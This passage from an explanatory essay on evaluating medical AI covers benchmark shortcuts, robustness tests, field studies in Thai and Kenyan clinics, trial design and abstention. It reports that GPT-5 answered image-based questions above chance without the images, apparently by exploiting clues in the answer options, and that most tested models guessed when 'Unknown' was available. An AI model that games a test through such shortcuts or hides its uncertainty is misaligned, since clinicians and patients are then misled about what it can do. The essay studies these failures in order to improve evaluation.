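GPT-5 loses less than 4 points on the JAMA questions without the images, so a high score there is poor evidence that a model can read a scan. Its result on the 175 NEJM questions is more troubling, because clinicians had agreed that these require the image. Guessing among five options would give 20 percent, but GPT-5 got 38 percent without the image. Replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions lowered its score to chance. The clue was therefore probably in the original combination of options, which a clinician would not have when seeing a patient.

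Reordering the answer options did little harm. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 66 to 56 without the image but rose from 116 to 124 with the image, which is closer to real use. Changes this small may be due to chance. Swapping the images caused a much larger drop, although Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

GPT-4o's 3.4 percent is in one respect the best result in the table, because the model often refused to answer when the image was missing, as a careful doctor would. The scoring rule counted each refusal as an error. The prompts also told every model to reply only with an option, which left little room to point out that something was missing. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", four of the five models they tested this way got more questions right without the image, even though "Unknown" would have been the honest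 choice.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Gu and colleagues found modest improvement from one generation to the next, even on the altered questions. Recent benchmarks don't always test models without the images, though. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which used 298 radiology questions, did not, so it could not isolate what the images contributed.

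Similar effects appear with text-only questions. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a test of six models on 68 exam questions in which small changes to the answer choices cut some scores from 80 to 42 percent. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated the search for failures in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. Their program altered questions that a model had answered correctly, checked the response and tried again, for up to five rounds. These alterations turned 94 percent of the correct answers into wrong ones.

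That figure measures worst-case robustness, but it is easy to misread as an error rate. If each attempt had an independent 43 percent chance of breaking a model's answer, five attempts would be enough to break 94 percent of its answers. Most of the models failed within three rounds, so their failure rate per attempt was probably higher, but ordinary users don't search for failures in this way. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform on a typical day on the ward.

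How realistic the alterations are therefore matters a great deal. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that 58 percent of studies reported involving experts. Clinicians wrote the 60 cases in a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. Its failures were concentrated among the most and least urgent cases, so an average over all cases would have hidden the most dangerous failures.

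The same model can give different predictions for the same image when it runs on different computing systems. Hospitals often run large models on several processors at once, with software that rounds and adds numbers in a different order. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show an abdominal CT scan that one setup classified correctly and another classified as a chest X-ray. They searched for slight changes to images that would make the setups disagree, and found them for 21 to 43 percent of images with vision models and 32 to 98 percent with models that also process text. Ordinary images should cause far fewer disagreements, but a hospital would still do well to test a model on the system that will run it.

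### A written specification for each task

There are too many possible alterations to test them all, and many developers currently test none. Xian and colleagues examined over 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4 percent of them. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33.3 percent, was consistent performance across several datasets. This evidence is weak because it is usually unclear how the datasets are related, and two of them may share a shortcut. Developers had used data from external sites to assess only 9.8 percent of the models, or five models if the total was 51, which fits the published percentages.

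Xian and colleagues propose a written robustness specification for each task. It lists the conditions under which the model must keep working, chosen because they are likely and would matter. Xian and colleagues do not cite the 2024 comment, so their proposal appears to be independent.

One of their examples is a chatbot that helps people request over-the-counter medicines. Its specification covers conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, dosage limits, drug interactions, typos and questions about drugs that don't exist. The chatbot must refuse requests for prescription drugs, and it may refuse to continue if a patient won't provide enough information.

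Each entry can become a small test. A tester might take a stored case in which someone on a blood thinner asks for ibuprofen, add typing errors, remove the patient's age and check whether the chatbot still warns about bleeding. Conventional robustness tests often allow any change up to a fixed number of letters, which produces many texts that no customer would write.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the list describes the domain of changes but not the tolerance, since the example doesn't state how many missed interactions would be acceptable. Xian and colleagues want specifications to inform numerical risk thresholds, but somebody still has to set those thresholds. Combinations are another difficulty, because the chatbot's nine entries form 36 pairs, and a model that handles typing errors and missing information separately may fail when both occur together.

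The entries about refusal are perhaps the most useful for open-ended models. A tester can't list every question a customer might ask, but can check whether the chatbot declines a varied sample of questions outside its task. This check would be less useful for an assistant meant to help with anything on the ward, because few questions would fall outside its task.

### The people who use the answers

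Even a complete specification would cover only the model's output. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* states that its benchmark does not evaluate effects on the quality of decisions or on patient outcomes, and neither do the other tests described here. A pharmacist may notice that the chatbot has missed a drug interaction, or may be too busy to check. A patient may leave out a symptom that a clinician writing a test case would have put first, or may ignore a correct warning.

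These reactions can matter as much as the error rate. Suppose a model is wrong in 8 percent of cases and staff catch three-quarters of its mistakes, so 2 percent of patients are affected. A second model is wrong in only 4 percent of cases, but staff trust it more and catch only a quarter of its mistakes, so 3 percent of patients are affected. Tests on stored data can show that the second model is more accurate, but not that it would do more harm.

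## Evidence from clinical use: trials, field studies and deployed systems

An accurate model may not improve care, because people supply its input and weigh its output against other evidence. A nurse may give it a blurred photograph, or a doctor may overrule a correct answer. Researchers can only find out how often such problems occur by studying people as they use the model.

### An eye scanner in Thai clinics

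One of the first studies of this kind is now of historical interest, because it dates from 2020 and concerns a narrow image classifier. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who were using a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, who could wait 10 weeks for a result. The system was more than 90 percent accurate and was meant to give a result in 10 minutes.

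In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed its protocol, without changing the model, so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey.

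Accuracy remained high in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) studied 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91.4 percent of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked its work. Google has since licensed its model to partners in India and Thailand and reports more than 600,000 screenings. That figure shows that clinics can fit the system into their work, but it doesn't measure how many people have kept their sight because of it.

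### Language models in the hands of patients and doctors

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 participants in the UK to identify the condition in medical scenarios and choose what to do. They randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Bean and colleagues concluded that people are better off searching online or using their own judgment than asking a chatbot. According to Nature Asia (2026), they checked 30 conversations by hand and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

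Newer models have replaced all three and may be better at asking for missing details. The study is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots. But benchmarks and simulated conversations did not predict these problems, so a high score on either is not enough to show that a newer chatbot has solved them.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for questions from doctors. Its benchmark uses 100 cases in which a generalist had asked a specialist for written advice. Working alone, AI systems gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test.

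In a randomized study that they later added to the paper, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of these cases. They handled two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The score combined precision, P, the share of recommended actions that experts considered appropriate, with recall, R, the share of appropriate actions that the plan included:

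F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Both quantities gave more weight to actions with more serious consequences. Physicians scored significantly higher when they had access to AI, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Physicians with AI still scored lower than leading models alone, partly because they left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Adding all of its suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

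The scoring may exaggerate the models' lead. A physician's plan that is entirely sound but covers only half of what the experts wanted scores 0.67 (P = 1, R = 0.5). Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may provide without writing them down, and the automated grader often counted implied actions as missing. The study also measured written plans, not patient outcomes. OpenAI has since released newer models than GPT-5.4, so the scores of the models alone are already out of date.

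Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes in a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. They randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool based on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The tool read the officer's notes during the consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses.

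Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment matters because the 16 clinics contributed different shares of patients to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the group with the tool and less than 9 percent of the controls. The benefit appeared only after adjustment and was not statistically significant even then, so it is weak evidence that the tool helps patients. The trial also could not rule out a small benefit, because its planners chose the sample size to detect a halving of the failure rate.

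Officers with the tool wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 consultations, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74 percent higher than those of officers without it. Some of this improvement may come from text the model wrote, since officers could copy its suggestions into the record.

The trial also shows that the effect of the alerts depends heavily on how officers respond. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which signalled a critical concern about the officer's notes, and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe in 92 percent of cases. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. The experts judged the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 72 percent of cases. A more accurate model would not help much with alerts that officers already ignore without good reason.

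Clinicians can also follow bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, before the trial. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. In 118 records, however, risks in the clinician's first notes were gone from the final version. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of all records, but this caution did not reliably protect patients from harmful advice.

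### The people who grade the answers

These results depend on experts' judgments, which can be unreliable too. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people assessed medical answers from language models. Most panels had five or fewer members, often from a single specialty. Many used five-point scales or rubrics that the researchers had devised, and studies defined terms such as accuracy differently. A score of 4 out of 5 may therefore mean different things in different studies.

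Wu and colleagues were more careful than most. Three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9, and their ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5 percent of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Treating a two-point difference as agreement is generous, because omitting an action rated 7 counts as a mild error, while omitting one rated 9 counts as a severe error with 24 times the weight. To compensate, Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

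They also compared their automated grader with physicians using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.784 between physicians and 0.804 between physicians and the grader. An automated grader can therefore replace a physician for matching answers to a fixed list of actions. However, someone still has to write the list, and there won't be one for a question nobody anticipated.

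### Testing AI like a drug

Randomized trials of medical AI are rare. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites an analysis of 521 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only 22 of which had been tested in a randomized trial. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, support such trials but argue that randomization alone does not make their results meaningful.

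Grote, Freiesleben and Berens are mainly concerned about the physicians. They cite a study in which inexperienced dermatologists benefited a lot from an AI system and experienced ones only slightly. When experienced dermatologists gave up a confident diagnosis to agree with the system, they tended to be wrong. The average benefit in a trial therefore depends on who takes part, and many early trials had only four to eight clinicians. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior doctors into two equal groups, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all the senior doctors will be in the same group.

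Genin and Grote would rather randomize each pairing of a physician with a patient, so that every physician works both with and without the AI. Wu and colleagues used a similar design. Agweyu and colleagues rejected it because officers who had learned from the tool might treat their control patients differently. With 103 officers, they could also rely more on chance to balance experience between the groups. The better design for a trial depends on how many clinicians take part and how much they are likely to learn from the AI.

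Clinicians may also work harder when they know researchers are comparing them with a machine. A 2020 colonoscopy trial tried to prevent this with a sham system that drew attention to bubbles and faeces instead of polyps. Genin and Grote object that the sham hinders clinicians in the comparison group, which makes the real system look better, and that it puts patients at risk. They suggest having a human in another room produce the alerts for the comparison group. They also recommend trials longer than a few weeks, because clinicians need time to learn a system's weaknesses and may later rely on it too much.

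Trials should also measure outcomes for patients where possible, since these are more meaningful than diagnostic accuracy. A system that finds more tiny polyps, for example, may only lead to more unnecessary procedures. Researchers are tempted to measure accuracy because an AI system that gives a diagnosis does not treat anyone, and patient outcomes are much harder to measure. By one estimate that Agweyu and colleagues report, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as death and hospitalization.

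The comparison with drugs also has limits. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, start from an argument by the philosopher Alex London. Doctors often don't know how a drug works, yet they trust it because trials show that it does, so perhaps they could trust opaque AI systems on the same basis. Ratti and Zuchowski accept trials as a model but deny that the procedure carries over unchanged. In the later version of the paper, they point out that a trial establishes only that a molecule is useful at a certain dose, for certain patients and for a certain purpose. They want developers to document the equivalent conditions for an AI system, including its users, hardware, data and intended use, so that a hospital can compare them with its own.

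Unlike a molecule, however, a foundation model usually changes after the trial. Genin and Grote left the discussion of systems that change after training to others. The Kenyan trial, published in June 2026, used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to do better.

A simple formula helps to separate what such a trial can still establish. For each task, let w be its share of all uses, e the model's error rate and c the share of errors that users catch. The share of uses that end in an uncaught error is then

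H = Σ w·e·(1 − c),

summed over all tasks. Suppose 90 percent of uses are summaries, where the model errs 2 percent of the time and staff catch half of the errors. The other 10 percent are questions about doses, where it errs 10 percent of the time and staff catch 80 percent. H is 1.1 percent. If dose questions grow to 40 percent of uses, H rises to 1.4 percent. If staff also become less careful and catch only half of the dosing errors, it reaches 2.6 percent, although nobody has touched the model.

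A trial that reports only the overall result can't separate changes in the mix of tasks, the model's error rates and the share of errors that staff catch. If researchers also record the tasks and the errors that staff catch, some of the evidence remains useful after an update. A hospital can measure the new error rates on stored cases and take the mix of tasks from its logs. But it has to observe again what share of errors staff catch, because a better model may make them less watchful. For a task that did not come up in the trial, it has neither an error rate nor any evidence about how staff respond. A trial of one version for one use can support that use and show whether people work well with the tool, but it can't support open-ended use of later versions.

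### Knowing when not to answer

A model that could indicate when it is likely to be wrong would reduce this dependence on trials. The 2024 comment cites a 2021 paper by Benjamin Kompa and colleagues on communicating uncertainty in medical machine learning. Grote published *Trustworthy Medical AI Systems Need to Know When They Don't Know* that same year, 2021. The basic technique is to give each answer a confidence score and withhold answers whose scores fall below a threshold.

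Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong and passes the 200 with the lowest confidence scores to a doctor. If these include 60 of the errors, only 20 remain among the other 800 cases, and the error rate falls from 8 to 2.5 percent. If the score is unrelated to accuracy, the 200 cases will include only about 16 errors, so the error rate among the rest stays at about 8 percent and the doctor still has 200 extra cases to review. A useful score must therefore be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. For staff to read it as a probability, it must also be calibrated, so that about 90 percent of answers with a score of 90 percent are correct.

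Declining to answer also has drawbacks. In the Thai clinics, patients had to travel when the system rejected their images. An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected cases doesn't reflect these drawbacks. A system that declines a fifth of cases and gets 95 percent of the rest right gives only 76 percent of patients a correct answer.

It is less clear what to score for a language model. The probability it assigns to its next word depends on phrasing as well as facts, and a paragraph may contain nine correct statements and one dangerous one. Omissions are even harder to score, because high confidence can be justified for every statement in an answer that leaves out an urgent test. The colours in the Kenyan tool showed how serious the concerns about the officer's notes were, not how likely the model was to be right, so they did not solve this problem.

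There is little evidence that current models signal uncertainty well in medicine. Wu and colleagues state that models cannot do so reliably, but they did not test this. When Gu and colleagues tested models with the images missing, most guessed even when "Unknown" was an option, though newer models have since replaced them. Review by a second model is more promising because it can catch some errors. In Wu and colleagues' tests, review by a model from another company improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than having a model review its own work. Disagreement between models might also serve as a warning, but a hospital would have to check that disagreement predicts errors in its own cases.

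Regulators have started to ask for information about AI systems' limitations and uncertainty, though this does not ensure that the systems' confidence scores are accurate. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that state their limitations, and the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance includes uncertainty in monitoring after approval.

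The alternative is to limit the task in advance and let people decide when to step in. Suppose a regulator allowed an AI system to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they were issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

This approach could work for a foundation model or a simpler system, because the limits apply to what it may prescribe. How much each stage could establish depends on the number of cases reviewed. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, that upper limit would be about 0.6 percent. If the developer replaced the model after 400 patients, the reviewers would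 have only 100 cases from the new version when they moved to weekly samples.
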